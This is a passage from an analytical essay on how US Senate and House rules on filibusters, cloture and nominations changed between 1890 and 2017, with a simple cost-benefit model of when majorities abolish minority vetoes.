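The compromise let three-fifths of all senators, rather than two-thirds of those voting, end debate on most business. If all 100 voted, supporters needed 60 votes instead of 67, and a minority needed 41 instead of 34 to block. The Senate kept the two-thirds requirement for changes to its standing rules.

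The fourth step suggests that procedure held the majority back, because opponents found another way to prolong debate after the majority had won the argument about its powers. Procedure explains the fifth step less well. The majority had already overridden one objection and could have tried to override the next, but enough senators preferred to settle.

Beth compares this with an earlier revolt in the House. By 1910 Speaker Cannon held the powers that Reed had built up, and he used them to keep rules changes off the floor. George Norris, a Republican, claimed that the Constitution entitled his proposal to a hearing. The House overruled Cannon and adopted the proposal. A year later it rejected the same claim on another proposal, and some members who had voted both ways explained that the first vote was a "revolutionary act" forced on them by circumstances. Beth thinks the House had concluded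 that members could stall its business with endless rules changes if the principle stood. The Senate's reversal in 1975 looks similar, because senators used the threat of majority rule to get a lower threshold and then disowned it before anyone could use it against them.

### Why did the House go further?

One answer is that the majority parties differed in size and unity. Douglas Dion, in *Turning the Legislative Thumbscrew* (1997), argues that small majorities are the most likely to cut back minority rights. A party with few votes to spare tends to vote together, the minority responds with obstruction, and the majority then changes the rules. This fits 1890 very well, and it fits 1891, when a large Democratic majority restored the veto. It fits 1894 less well, because the Democrats had fewer seats than before but were divided. They needed the rule partly because they could not get their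 own members to supply a quorum.

In *Institutional Change in the House of Representatives, 1867–1998* (2000), Eric Schickler instead finds that rules tend to favour the majority party when the views of the median member of the whole House move closer to it. The Republican victory before 1890 fits this too. But in 1891 a much larger Democratic majority should have moved the median towards the Democrats, yet they restored the disappearing quorum, which helped the minority. They abolished it when their majority shrank. Schickler's theory covers more than a century of changes, so two cases that don't fit do not refute it. For the disappearing quorum, though, the number of votes the majority could spare seems to have mattered more than the median member's views.

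Neither theory does much to explain why the two chambers diverged, because the same party held both for one Congress. In 1890 Reed's House passed the bill for federal supervision of elections, which would have helped protect Black voters in the South. Democrats filibustered it in the Senate. In January 1891 Republican leaders there proposed to let a majority end debate, but some western Republicans who cared more about silver joined the Democrats and set both the proposal and the bill aside. So although Republicans had a majority in each chamber, they lacked a majority in the Senate for changing the rules.

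That defeat supports the view that the filibuster survived because enough senators wanted to keep it, or at least wanted something else more than they wanted to end it. It also shows that seat counts can be a misleading measure of party strength, because the deciding senators had a different priority from their leaders.

Binder's *Minority Rights, Majority Rule* (1997) gives more weight to inherited rules. She argues that a majority party curtails minority rights when it needs to and is strong enough, but that the rules it inherits affect how strong it has to be. Reed had a considerable advantage because the House had not yet adopted rules for the new Congress when he counted the silent members, so he had no standing rule to break. He had told the Rules Committee to hold back its proposals until the House had settled the disputed seats. Oleszek notes that the House was working under general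 parliamentary law in the meantime.

The House had also dealt with filibusters against filibuster reform. In 1882, during another dispute over a seat, Reed, then an ordinary member, argued that members could not use delaying motions against a proposal to change the rules, and the Speaker agreed. The following year Reed persuaded the House to let a simple majority bring up a particular tariff bill through a special order, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms for considering a bill. Before that, leaders had generally needed unanimous consent or a two-thirds vote to take a bill out of turn.

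This reduced R, the cost of retaliation. A House majority that could set its own agenda did not need the minority's cooperation for daily business, so Democrats had little left to withhold. Senators still depended on unanimous consent for much of their work. Reed, as Speaker, also led the majority, so he could both plan the confrontation and rule on it. The Senate's presiding officer was the vice president, whom senators had not chosen.

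House members created these advantages over time. They established the special order and the limits on delaying motions by majority decisions, some of them only a few years before 1890. The 1975 vote shows that the Senate could have made similar decisions, although its rules made them harder, and Binder is right that this difficulty matters. Remote majoritarianism therefore explains the Senate better than a theory in which procedure alone constrains the majority, provided we consider how hard it is for the majority to use its power as well as whether it has that power.

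The kind of veto may also have mattered. Silent members either counted towards the quorum or they did not, so Reed had little room to compromise. The Senate could set the number of senators needed to block a bill anywhere from one to half of them. Suppose the deciding senator puts B at 10 and L + R at 9, so that she would vote to abolish the filibuster. If opponents of abolition offer a lower threshold for ending debate, which lets through measures worth 4 to her, abolition would gain her only the remaining 6. That is less than 9, so she would keep the filibuster. Its defenders gave up part of their power in 1917 and again in 1975, and those concessions probably helped them keep the rest.

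## Why did blocking become almost free for the minority?

In the 1950s, senators who wanted to block a bill usually had to hold the floor and talk, sometimes all night, which held up the rest of the Senate's work. Today senators can often block a bill by telling a party leader they object. Blocking now takes less time and effort and does less harm to a senator's reputation, even though the 1975 reform raised the number of votes needed to sustain a filibuster.

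### When a filibuster stopped everything

Senate majorities used to fight a filibuster by attrition, staying in the chamber until the speakers gave up. The political scientist Gregory Koger explains in The Monkey Cage's *Well, How Did We Get Here?* (2009) that a majority could win this way if the speakers tired, ran out of turns, or left a gap in which a vote could begin, because nobody can stop a vote once it has begun.

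Filibustering was hard physical work. A senator with the floor must stand and talk almost continuously, and cannot hand the floor to another senator. He can pause only to take a question, so his allies help by asking very long ones. The Congressional Research Service explains that each senator may speak only twice on a question in one legislative day, which lasts until the Senate adjourns. Leaders can stretch that day over a week by recessing overnight instead of adjourning. The speakers can then offer an amendment, which counts as a new question and gives each of them two more speeches.

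Filibustering senators also lost goodwill, because every other bill had to wait, including bills that they or their friends wanted, and the public could see who was responsible. A small group might accept this to stop a civil rights bill, but not to stop every bill it mildly disliked. The filibuster could also fail. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke for 24 hours in 1957 against a civil rights bill that passed anyway, and Good Authority, a political science site, notes that the Senate of the 1930s waited out several filibusters.

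But attrition was also hard on the majority. Any senator who has the floor can suggest that a quorum is absent. The presiding officer normally has no authority to count heads, so the clerk calls the roll, and if the objector insists, 51 senators must appear before business can go on. One obstructing senator can do this at three in the morning while the rest of his side sleeps. The majority has to keep 51 members close by, so a party with 53 seats can spare only two. Counting silent members as present, as Speaker Reed did, would not help, because these senators have gone home.

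Lyndon Johnson, then majority leader, tried to outlast a filibuster of a civil rights bill in early 1960, and senators slept on cots in the Old Senate Chamber. The attempt failed, and so did a cloture vote. His successor, Mike Mansfield, concluded that waiting out filibusters wasted time and damaged the Senate's image, and he pressed senators to use cloture instead. In August 1962 they invoked it on a communications satellite bill for the first time in more than 30 years.

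Koger thinks this change of tactics was the main reason filibusters became common. If the majority responds to a filibuster by filing for cloture, the minority no longer needs stamina, only enough votes to defeat cloture.

### Two tracks, and then no debate at all

In the early 1970s Mansfield and his deputy, Robert Byrd, began asking for unanimous consent to set a filibustered bill aside for part of the day so the Senate could work on something else. This practice, called two-tracking, lets the Senate keep several measures pending at once, so a filibuster stops only the bill being filibustered.

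Both sides had reason to agree to the two-track system. The majority could pass its other bills, and the obstructing senators could stop talking without losing anything, because the Senate could not vote on a bill it had set aside. They also stopped annoying colleagues who had no part in the dispute. Proposals to restore the talking filibuster depend on the leader refusing to use two tracks. He can still do this, but he then gives up the time he needs for other business.

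Senators also found that they often did not have to begin a debate. They can place a "hold" by telling their party's leader that they would prefer the Senate not to take up a bill or nomination. Beth and colleagues explain that a hold has no formal force under the rules. It is an implied threat to filibuster, and a leader who is short of floor time may decide not to spend several days on a measure he expects to fail. Observers call this a silent filibuster because nothing happens on the floor.

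If the leader asks for unanimous consent anyway, one senator can refuse it by saying "I object". Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn’t Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation* points out that the objector does not have to speak at length or win a vote. The majority must then complete the whole cloture process, even for a measure it had hoped to pass in a minute. A lone objector cannot defeat a bill that 60 senators are determined to pass, but may still defeat a minor one because no leader will spend a week on it.

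### Who has to turn up

The 1975 reform also made it easier for the minority to stay away, because the threshold no longer fell when opponents were absent. Under the old rule, the U.S. Senate's record shows, a motion to end debate on abolishing the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, failed 53 to 34 on 29 September 1970. Because only 87 senators voted, the motion was five votes short of a two-thirds majority of 58, instead of the 67 it would have needed if all 100 senators had voted.

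The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* (2026) records 47 votes for cloture and 37 against on 20 March 2026, during the dispute over Homeland Security funding. Sixteen senators did not vote, but supporters still needed 60 votes. The motion would also have failed under the old rule, which required two-thirds of those voting, or 56. But if all 53 Republicans had voted for cloture, opponents would have needed at least 27 votes to block it under the old rule, while under the present rule they need none.

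The absolute count can't be the main reason for the rise in filibusters, because opponents could also stay away under the rule of 1949 to 1959, yet filibusters remained uncommon. Koger finds, however, that filibustering increased after the 1975 change. Perhaps an absolute count helps the minority much more once the majority has stopped trying to wear down its opponents.

### What the cloture counts can show

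The official figures suggest an enormous rise. In the table below, the figures up to 2012 come from the U.S. Senate's *Senate Action on Cloture Motions*. For 2021–22, the 336 motions come from the Senate's *Cloture Motions*, and the votes come from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024).

| Congress | Motions filed | Votes on cloture | Cloture invoked |
|---|---|---|---|
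| 1917–18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1969–70 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 1971–72 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| 1973–74 | 44 | 31 | 9 |
| 1991–92 | 60 | 48 | 23 |
| 2005–06 | 68 | 54 | 34 |
| 2007–08 | 139 | 112 | 61 |
| 2011–12 | 115 | 73 | 41 |
| 2021–22 | 336 | 289 | 270 |
| January 2025 to 20 May 2026 | 253 | – | – |

Senators filed 58 cloture motions in the 54 years to 1970, and 68 in the next four years. But Beth and colleagues, writing for the Congressional Research Service, warn against treating such figures as a count of filibusters. Supporters of a measure can file for cloture when its opponents aren't filibustering, and opponents can filibuster without supporters filing for cloture.

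The count misses any filibuster that supporters wait out and any bill that a leader never brings to the floor because he expects to lose. It also misses the agreements the Senate sometimes made before 2013 to limit debate on a nomination and require 60 votes to approve it. Under these agreements, nobody needed to file for cloture, but the minority could still block the nomination.

The count also includes motions where nobody seems to have been filibustering. On 13 May 2026 senators voted 99 to 0 for cloture on a motion to take up a resolution that would withhold their own pay during a government shutdown. The R Street Institute argues that majority leaders now use cloture pre-emptively to speed up business, regardless of how much debate senators want. The 2013 change on nominations gave them even more reason to do so. Of the 39 motions filed in 2026 up to 20 May, 23 concerned nominations,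 and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) lists one judicial nominee for whom a vote of 45 to 33 was enough. Beth and colleagues therefore think that figures from before and after the change cannot be compared.

People also disagree about what counts as one filibuster. The Homeland Security bill had four cloture motions and seven failed votes between 12 February and 26 March 2026. The journalist Glenn Kessler has proposed counting all the motions on a measure as a single filibuster, and counting only filibusters that succeed. Good Authority objects to both. Leaving out failed filibusters does hide the time the majority spent overcoming them. But all seven votes on the Homeland Security bill were on whether to take it up, so counting them as seven filibusters would exaggerate how often the minority chose to block.

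Koger tried to avoid these problems by searching news stories for the word "filibuster". He found an average of 3.2 filibusters a year from 1951 to 1960 and 16.5 a year from 1981 to 2004, about five times as many. Over the same two periods, cloture motions rose from 0.2 a year to 29. Senators filed only two in the first period, when Koger counted about 32 filibusters, and 700 in the second. So most of the increase in cloture motions came from a change in how the Senate responded to obstruction.

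His measure has the opposite weakness, because it depends on what reporters notice. A hold that quietly keeps a bill off the floor may never reach a newspaper. Koger accepts that his figures are incomplete, and compares spotting a filibuster in the modern Senate to "handing out speeding tickets at the Indy 500". So filibusters have probably increased more than fivefold, but by much less than the official table suggests.

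### Tracking, time or party?

The timing fits two-tracking well, since cloture motions more than tripled in the Congress of 1971–72 and nearly doubled again in the next. But Mansfield had turned to cloture a decade earlier, and he and Byrd adopted two-tracking because filibusters were already getting in the way. Two-tracking is better seen as the second stage of the change that Koger describes. The Senate had already stopped making a bill's opponents talk, and two-tracking let it take up other business while they blocked the bill.

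A second explanation is that floor time became too scarce for the majority to wait out filibusters. Brookings' figures support this for the early years. The Senate held 541 recorded votes in 1963–64 and 1,138 in 1973–74, although it sat for about 10 per cent fewer hours. Koger adds that air travel made it easier for senators to be elsewhere, and that many wanted a Tuesday-to-Thursday working week. This helps explain why the majority gave up waiting, but it explains the later growth in obstruction less well. In 2011–12 the Senate sat for almost as long as in 1973–74 but held only 486 recorded votes. Obstruction may have caused some of that fall, since a bill that never reaches the floor produces no votes.

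Koger tested the common alternative explanation, hostility between the parties. He found that from 1901 to 2004 filibusters were, if anything, less common when the parties were further apart. In the early twentieth century the parties were far apart but senators seldom filibustered. He takes the result "with a grain of salt", and he is right to be cautious. Blocking took a lot of effort in those years, so they don't show what hostile parties do when it is easy.

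Party competition seems to matter once cloture has become the usual response. Defeating cloture takes 41 votes, which are easiest to find in a united party, whereas a war of attrition takes only a few determined speakers. Competition also fits the jump in 2007–08 better than the other explanations do, because the number of motions doubled while the cloture threshold and the two-track system stayed the same. Some of that jump may have come from leaders filing earlier, but leaders have more reason to file early when they expect the other party to block. Koger's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* connects the two explanations. Minority parties give up very little by blocking, and majority parties may find it easier to make a show of fighting than to pass a law.

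### How small blocks add up

Easy blocking also affects whether the filibuster survives. Suppose a minority dislikes 12 bills, each by a different amount from 1 to 12, and blocks a bill whenever its dislike exceeds the effort of blocking, measured on the same scale. The minority stops only the two bills it dislikes most if the effort is 10, but stops 11 bills if the effort is 1.

The deciding senator in the majority votes to abolish the filibuster when B > L + R. Suppose each blocked bill is worth 1 to her. She thinks her party has an even chance of losing the majority and would then want to block just as many of the other side's bills. She would lose 3 from retaliation.

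| Invented case | Bills blocked | B | L | R | L + R | Filibuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking costs 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Survives |
| Blocking costs 1 | 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 3 | 8.5 | Falls |

When blocking is easy, the filibuster is also more valuable to her as future protection, so L rises too. But she has only an even chance of needing that protection, while the minority is blocking her party's bills now. With these numbers, the filibuster falls once the minority blocks more than six bills. If she were certain to lose the majority, L would rise as fast as B, and she would keep the filibuster however many bills the minority blocked. R may also shrink, because a minority that already objects to nearly everything has little cooperation left to withdraw.

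The minority could protect the filibuster by using it less, but no single senator has much reason to hold back. A senator who blocks one more bill gets what he wants at once and adds only a little to B. If the majority eventually loses patience and abolishes the filibuster, his whole party loses the veto, including colleagues who were saving it for something more important.

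## Why did the Senate end most nomination filibusters in 2013 but not in 2005?

In May 2005 a Republican majority came within a day of trying to end the filibuster for judges. In November 2013 a Democratic majority ended it for almost all nominees. Both majorities had 55 seats, counting allied independents, and a vice president of their own party to break ties. Stopping the change would have taken six dissenters from the majority in either year. Seven Republicans pledged to oppose it in 2005, but only three Democrats voted against it in 2013.

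### Ten blocked judges

The president nominates federal judges, who serve for life once the Senate confirms them. The parties fight hardest over the regional appeals courts. Oleszek (2005) notes in *The "Memorandum of Understanding"* that these courts decided more than 63,000 cases a year while the Supreme Court decided about 80, so their rulings are usually final.

Under President Clinton, a Republican Senate gave more than 60 of his judicial nominees no hearing or left them waiting for years. A majority can do this quietly because it controls the committees. Democrats were in the minority from 2003, so they used the filibuster to block ten of George W. Bush's nominees to the appeals courts. One was Miguel Estrada, nominated to the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal regulations. All seven cloture votes on his nomination failed.

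Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader, proposed giving every nominee a vote after 100 hours of debate. Harry Reid, the Democratic minority leader, rejected any limit on judicial filibusters. Their talks collapsed on 16 May 2005. Two days later Frist called up Priscilla Owen, whom the Democrats had blocked for years, and a cloture vote was due on 24 May. He expected to lose that vote and then use the nuclear option. Reid threatened to respond by drastically slowing almost all Senate business, according to PBS's *Senate Compromise Ends Filibuster Showdown*.

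Nobody knows for certain whether Frist had the votes. A supporter of the change, speaking in the Congressional Record (2005), believed that Frist had "quite clearly achieved a majority" some weeks earlier, and said that serious talks on a compromise began only then.

### The Gang of Fourteen

On 23 May seven Republicans and seven Democrats, soon known as the Gang of Fourteen, signed an agreement that had five main terms:

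1. They would vote for cloture on Owen and two other appeals court nominees, Janice Rogers Brown and William Pryor.
2. They made no promise about two more, William Myers and Henry Saad.
3. They would filibuster future judicial nominees only "under extraordinary circumstances", in the wording that JURIST's *Memorandum on judicial nominations and filibusters* (2005) reproduces. Each of them would decide what counted as extraordinary.
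4. Until the end of that Congress, they would oppose any change to the rules, or any new interpretation of them, that forced a vote on a judge.
5. They urged the president to consult senators of both parties before he nominated anyone.

Without the seven Republicans, Frist had 48 votes, two short of the 50 he needed with Vice President Cheney breaking the tie. Roll Call's *Deal Averts Showdown* (2005) reported that the agreement left him unable to go ahead. Without the seven Democrats, the minority had 38 votes and needed 41 to sustain a filibuster. Six Republicans and five Democrats would have been enough to block both sides.

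The agreement also gave the Democrats a reason to keep their word. The Heritage Foundation's *Legislative Lowdown* (2005) reported that three of the Republican signers, John Warner, Lindsey Graham and Mike DeWine, had said publicly that they would back the nuclear option if the Democratic signers joined in "casual" filibusters. Their votes would have raised Frist's total from 48 to 51. A single senator in the minority usually has little reason to hold back from filibustering, but here a few identifiable senators could lose the filibuster for their whole party by blocking too many judges.

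The Senate soon confirmed Owen, Brown and Pryor. Twelve Democrats voted for cloture on Pryor, though only two Democrats voted to confirm him, according to Confirmation Tales' *Senate Democrats Quickly Sour on Gang of 14 Agreement*. Myers and Saad later withdrew. Of the ten nominees whom the Democrats had blocked, five eventually became appeals court judges.

The promise also covered the Supreme Court. In January 2006 all fourteen voted for cloture on Samuel Alito, and the Senate confirmed him 58 to 42. His 42 opponents could have blocked him if they had all voted against cloture.

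### Why the agreement ran out

The agreement bound 14 senators for one Congress, and they never settled what "extraordinary circumstances" meant. Gerhardt and Painter (2011), in *Extraordinary Circumstances*, record that DeWine and the Democrat Joseph Lieberman said they would know such circumstances when they saw them. Graham thought they required a problem with a nominee's character, ethics or qualifications, "not an ideological bent". Another signer, quoted by Oleszek, thought extreme ideological positions would count too.

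Gerhardt and Painter say the agreement held for the rest of Bush's presidency. But the Democrats' promise restrained them for only about 19 months, because they won the Senate in November 2006 and could then stop his nominees in committee.

The Republicans were in the minority when President Obama took office in 2009. In May 2011 the four Republican signers still in the Senate all helped filibuster Goodwin Liu, a nominee to the appeals court for the western states. Graham explained that Liu was an "ideologue", which is hard to reconcile with what he had said in 2005. But the agreement had expired more than four years earlier, and the Republicans no longer gained anything from restraint. The Democratic signers had obtained a promise to protect the filibuster in 2005, but by 2011 no such promise was in force.

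Republicans later filibustered Caitlin Halligan, a nominee to the D.C. Circuit. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, declared the "Gang of 14" agreement dead in *After Halligan Filibuster, "Gang Of 14" Deal Dead and Judiciary at Risk*.

### Two more bargains in 2013

In January 2013 the Senate adopted a temporary order that cut the limit on debate after cloture from 30 hours to two for district judges and eight for most executive posts. Reid, by then majority leader, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said they would consider further rules changes only through the regular procedure. According to Reid's speech in the Congressional Record on 21 November, the Republicans also promised to handle nominations promptly except in "extraordinary circumstances". Three weeks after the January agreement, they filibustered Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator and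 Obama's nominee for defense secretary.

In July the Democrats threatened to end the filibuster for executive nominees. They complained, for example, that the new consumer finance regulator had gone more than two years without a confirmed head. The two leaders agreed on a way to hold votes on nominees for several vacant posts, and the Democrats did not change the rule. That month Reid said on television, "We're not touching judges," which McConnell quoted against him in November.

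Reid claimed that nothing had changed since July, with 75 executive nominees waiting an average of 140 days for a vote. *GOP Exceeds Expectations…on Executive Branch Obstruction* (Baker 2013), a memo from a liberal advocacy group, added eleven executive nominees from the previous four months to its tally of those obstructed.

The final dispute was over the D.C. Circuit, where three of the 11 seats were vacant. In three weeks, Republicans blocked Patricia Millett, Cornelia Pillard and Robert Wilkins, arguing that the court did not have enough work for more judges. In *Nuclear Option*, a speech just after the vote of 21 November, Grassley (2013) put into the record an editorial saying that the court received 149 new appeals a year for each active judge, compared with a national average of 383. He said Republicans were applying a standard that Democrats had used against a Bush nominee in 2006.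 Republicans had also joined a 97 to 0 vote for another Obama nominee to the court that May.

Democrats answered that the court's regulatory and national security cases are unusually complex. Carl Levin added that the Republicans knew they could not pass a law to shrink the court, so they were refusing to fill its vacancies instead.

The objection to the court's size made compromise harder. In 2005 the two sides could divide five nominees into three who would get votes and two who might not. In 2013 Obama could not have satisfied Republicans by choosing more moderate nominees, because they objected to filling the seats at all.

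Only five of the Gang of Fourteen were still in the Senate when it voted 52 to 48 for the change. Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, supported it. Mark Pryor, also a Democrat, opposed it, as did the Republicans Graham, Susan Collins and John McCain.

Reid exempted the Supreme Court, which had no vacancy at the time. The Democrats would have gained nothing immediate by including it, and they would have lost a way to block a future Republican president's nominees. McConnell called it "wishful thinking" to expect the exemption to last. Grassley warned that Republicans would confirm Supreme Court justices with 51 votes when they had the chance, and they did so in 2017.

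### Were there really 168 filibusters?

Reid told the Senate that there had been 168 filibusters of nominees in the country's history, half of them under Obama. Jacobson (2013), in *Harry Reid says 82 presidential nominees have been blocked*, traced the figure to a Congressional Research Service count of cloture motions. That count starts in 1949, when the Senate first allowed cloture on nominations. Some nominees had faced several motions, so Jacobson also counted individual nominees. The table's figures for judges come from The Daily Beast's *Did the GOP Filibuster More Obama Court Nominees Than All Others Combined*.

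| What is counted | Before Obama | Under Obama, to November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloture motions on nominations | 86 | 82 |
| Nominees who faced a cloture motion | 68 | 79 |
| Judicial nominees who faced one | 36 | 36 |

Republicans replied that Reid had confused requests to end debate (cloture motions) with filibusters. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Dems' Filibuster Fraud* pointed out that the majority leader files nearly all cloture motions himself, and that 32 per cent of those filed in the Obama years were withdrawn before a vote. It said the Senate had confirmed 216 of Obama's lower court judges and defeated two.

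Beth and colleagues give this reply some support. Between 1949 and the 2013 change, supporters sought cloture on 143 nominations. The Senate held no cloture vote on 56 of them, and it eventually confirmed 118 of the 143. This total is four lower than Jacobson's, probably because it leaves out four nominees for whom cloture failed before the change but succeeded afterwards.

But a withdrawn cloture motion does not prove that nobody was obstructing, because opponents may have given way once Reid filed it. Democrats complained in the Congressional Record that Republicans had forced the Senate through the cloture process even for nominees it later confirmed unanimously. Counting only defeats also leaves out nominees who withdrew. In July 2013 PolitiFact cited an estimate that 38 had done so after Republican opposition.

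Reid's figure is therefore better evidence of delay than of defeat. On defeats alone, the Republicans had the stronger case. Grassley counted five judicial nominees stopped under Obama, including the three for the D.C. Circuit, and ten under Bush by 2005. National Review's *Dana Milbank's Absurd Filibuster Propaganda* put the totals at no more than 11 nominees under Obama and 14 under Bush.

### Why the compromise held only once

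The rule B > L + R explains the Senate's choices in 2005 and 2013 better than the number of blocked judges does. Under this rule, a majority uses the nuclear option when what the minority is blocking (B) outweighs future losses (L) plus retaliation (R). Judging by the number of blocked judges alone, the nuclear option would have been more likely in 2005 than in 2013.

The 2005 agreement gave the Republicans three judges at once and a good chance of getting most later ones, so they had little more to gain by abolishing the filibuster. In 2013 a similar promise would have been worth much less to the Democrats, who believed the Republicans had already broken two that year. McConnell denied that the Republicans had been obstructive and cited a 99 per cent confirmation rate for judges, but it was the Democrats who had to decide whether to trust another promise.

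B was also high in 2013 because confirmations do not need House approval. Republicans had controlled the House since 2011, so few Democratic bills could become law even if they passed the Senate. Obama could still act through federal agencies, whose regulations often came before the D.C. Circuit. McConnell made this point when he quoted an activist who said that the president's agenda "runs through the DC Circuit". Republican control of the House also helps explain why Reid left the filibuster on legislation in place, since ending it would have gained his party very little.

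R was probably lower in 2013 for the same reason. In 2005 the Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, so if Reid had carried out his threat to slow the Senate, he would have held up bills they could otherwise have passed. In 2013 the Democrats had fewer such bills to lose, and the Republicans were already delaying routine nominations.

The difference in L is harder to judge. Both majorities had reason to fear losing the Senate, and each lost it at the next election. The Democrats also knew that Frist had been prepared to end judicial filibusters in 2005, so they may have doubted that a Republican majority would keep the filibuster for them. This is only an inference, though Reid did say his party should accept the same rule when Republicans were in power.

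Principle seems to have changed few votes, because senators' views tended to change with their position. Grassley read out a 2006 statement in which a Democrat, clearly Reid, called the defeat of the nuclear option "my proudest moment as a minority leader". The Washington Times (2013) reported that Obama, as a senator in 2005, had warned that ending the filibuster would worsen gridlock.

Levin was an exception because he opposed the nuclear option in both years, although he agreed in 2013 that most nominees should get a majority vote. By contrast, at least three of the seven Republicans in the 2005 agreement were prepared to support the nuclear option if Democrats abused the agreement. If those three had changed sides, the other four could not have stopped Frist.

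### What happened to the judges?

Nash and Shepherd use a game-theoretic model in *Filibuster Change and Judicial Appointments* to show that the lower threshold changed which senator's support was decisive. They predict that presidents will choose judges closer to their own views, and that sitting judges who want promotion will change the signals they send.

*Going Nuclear* (Euster 2016), a master's thesis, found that nominations to the district and appeals courts were more likely to win confirmation under the new threshold. It used survival analysis, which tracks how long each nomination stays pending, and logistic regression, which estimates its chance of success.

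Confirmations also rose. McConnell put Obama's confirmed judges at 215 on the day of the change, and near the end of 2014 the Constitutional Accountability Center expected the total to reach 305. That is about 90 judges in 13 months, or seven a month, compared with fewer than four a month before. But the Democrats also had a backlog to clear and reason to hurry before they lost the Senate. The shorter debates agreed in January 2013 helped too, and simply comparing confirmations before and after November cannot separate their effect from that of the new threshold. *Nuclear Option Fizzles* (2021) deals with this by dividing judicial nominations into five periods according to the rules in force.

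Roll Call's *Senate on Record-Setting Filibuster Pace* (2013) counted 64 cloture votes that year and predicted more, because the majority could now win them without Republican help. Each one still took floor time, so the pace of confirmations depended on how much of it the majority was willing to use.

Majority cloture helps a president only if the majority wants to confirm his nominees, and the Republicans who took control of the Senate in January 2015 had little reason to confirm Obama's. By 30 April 2016 the Senate had confirmed 198 of his civilian nominees in that Congress, compared with 345 at the same point under Bush and 286 under Clinton. These figures, reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Study* (2016), come from a Congressional Research Service analysis that Senate Democrats had requested. Rackey and Bell, in *Nuclear fallout*, also found that confirmations became less efficient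 once different parties held the Senate and the presidency.

The evidence on what kind of judges reached the courts is less clear. Home-state senators could still stall nominees through the "blue slip", a committee custom that survived the 2013 vote, according to Good Authority's *How the partial death of the filibuster will shape the federal courts*. A later article, also called *Going Nuclear*, found that after the change, links to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, raised an appeals court nominee's chance of confirmation by about 20 per cent. This fits Nash and Shepherd's prediction. But Republican presidents choose most nominees with these links, and President Trump had a Republican Senate from 2017 to 2021, so some of the increase may reflect party control rather than the new threshold.

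## How did one rule change lead to the next after 2013?

After the 2013 vote, a minority could still filibuster a Supreme Court nominee and make the Senate spend days on any other nominee. Republican majorities ended the Supreme Court filibuster in 2017 and cut back the delays in 2019 and 2025. In 2016, before these changes, a Republican majority denied one of President Obama's Supreme Court nominees a vote without needing a filibuster or a new precedent.

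### The nominee without a hearing

Justice Antonin Scalia died on 13 February 2016, leaving four justices appointed by Republican presidents and four appointed by Democrats. Mitch McConnell, by then majority leader, said the same day that the next president should fill the seat. Obama nominated Merrick Garland, the chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, on 16 March. Committees play the central role in confirmations through investigations and hearings (Rybicki 2023, *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations*). The Judiciary Committee's Republican majority refused to hold a hearing, and the nomination expired on 3 January 2017.

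Republicans blocked Garland without a filibuster. Their 54 seats gave them more than enough votes to defeat cloture, but they also controlled the committee and the floor, so they could keep debate on him from ever beginning. Abolishing the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees in 2013 would not have helped him, because a majority can block a nominee by declining to act, without the rules that a minority needs.

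McConnell argued that voters should have a say in an election year, and cited a 1992 speech in which Joe Biden, then chairman of the Judiciary Committee, had proposed a similar delay. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, and McConnell's majority confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before the election. He said the cases differed because different parties had held the Senate and the presidency in 2016. This distinction is consistent, but it means the Senate should wait for voters only when its majority opposes the president.

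### Restraint as a repeated game

The law professor Mark Tushnet named such tactics "constitutional hardball" in a 2004 article of that title. The term describes moves that clearly fall within existing constitutional law but strain the unwritten understandings behind it. He thought politicians play hardball when they believe that losing could set their side back permanently. The Garland case fits well, because the Constitution does not explicitly require the Senate to vote on a nominee, and the seat would decide which party's appointees had a majority on the Court.

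Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, in *How Democracies Die* (2018), call the opposite habit forbearance, or not using a legal power to the full. They compare democracy to a game that both teams want to keep playing, so neither should antagonise the other so much that it refuses to play again.

L in the rule B > L + R depends on this kind of trust, which we can write as a separate term. Suppose a majority would gain G by breaking an unwritten rule now. Let p be the chance that it is in the minority next time, q the chance that the other party would then return its restraint, and H the harm it would avoid if so. If breaking the rule destroys any hope of restraint from the other side, holding back pays only when

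p × q × H > G.

With invented values of 0.5 for p and 20 for H, the left side is 10q. A majority that is 90 per cent sure the other party will return its restraint holds back unless it can gain more than 9. If a breach by the other party cuts that confidence to 30 per cent, the majority no longer holds back when it can gain 4. One breach can therefore lead to another for a smaller gain, even if neither party becomes more extreme.

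The same logic makes it hard to restore a limit on the majority once it has been removed. The Senate did revive two rules in 1999 and 2000, on spending bills and on negotiations with the House, that it had overridden in 1995 and 1996. But when Republicans took the majority in 2015, they kept the lower threshold they had condemned in 2013, and Democrats kept the changes of 2017 and 2019 when they regained the majority. A party that restored the old threshold would have given its opponents a veto, with little reason to expect the same in return.

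### Gorsuch, April 2017

President Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch to Scalia's seat. Democrats objected to his record and to how the seat had stayed open. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, spent two weeks with about a dozen senators of both parties looking for an agreement like the one reached in 2005. He said in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *I Hope We’ll See a Strong Bipartisan Commitment* that the effort failed because "we just don't have enough trust".

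The cloture vote on 6 April failed, with 55 votes in favor and 45 against. According to *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations* (Heitshusen 2017), McConnell voted against cloture himself because only a senator on the winning side may ask the Senate to reconsider a vote. He then followed the steps Harry Reid had used in 2013, claiming that Reid's precedent already covered the Supreme Court. The presiding officer correctly ruled that it did not, and the Senate overturned the ruling by 52 to 48. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had tried to postpone the matter and then to adjourn, but lost both votes by the same margin. The Senate confirmed Gorsuch the next day by 54 to 45.

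No justice has received 60 votes since. Democrats benefited in 2022, when they confirmed Ketanji Brown Jackson with 53.

### Did 2013 cause 2017?

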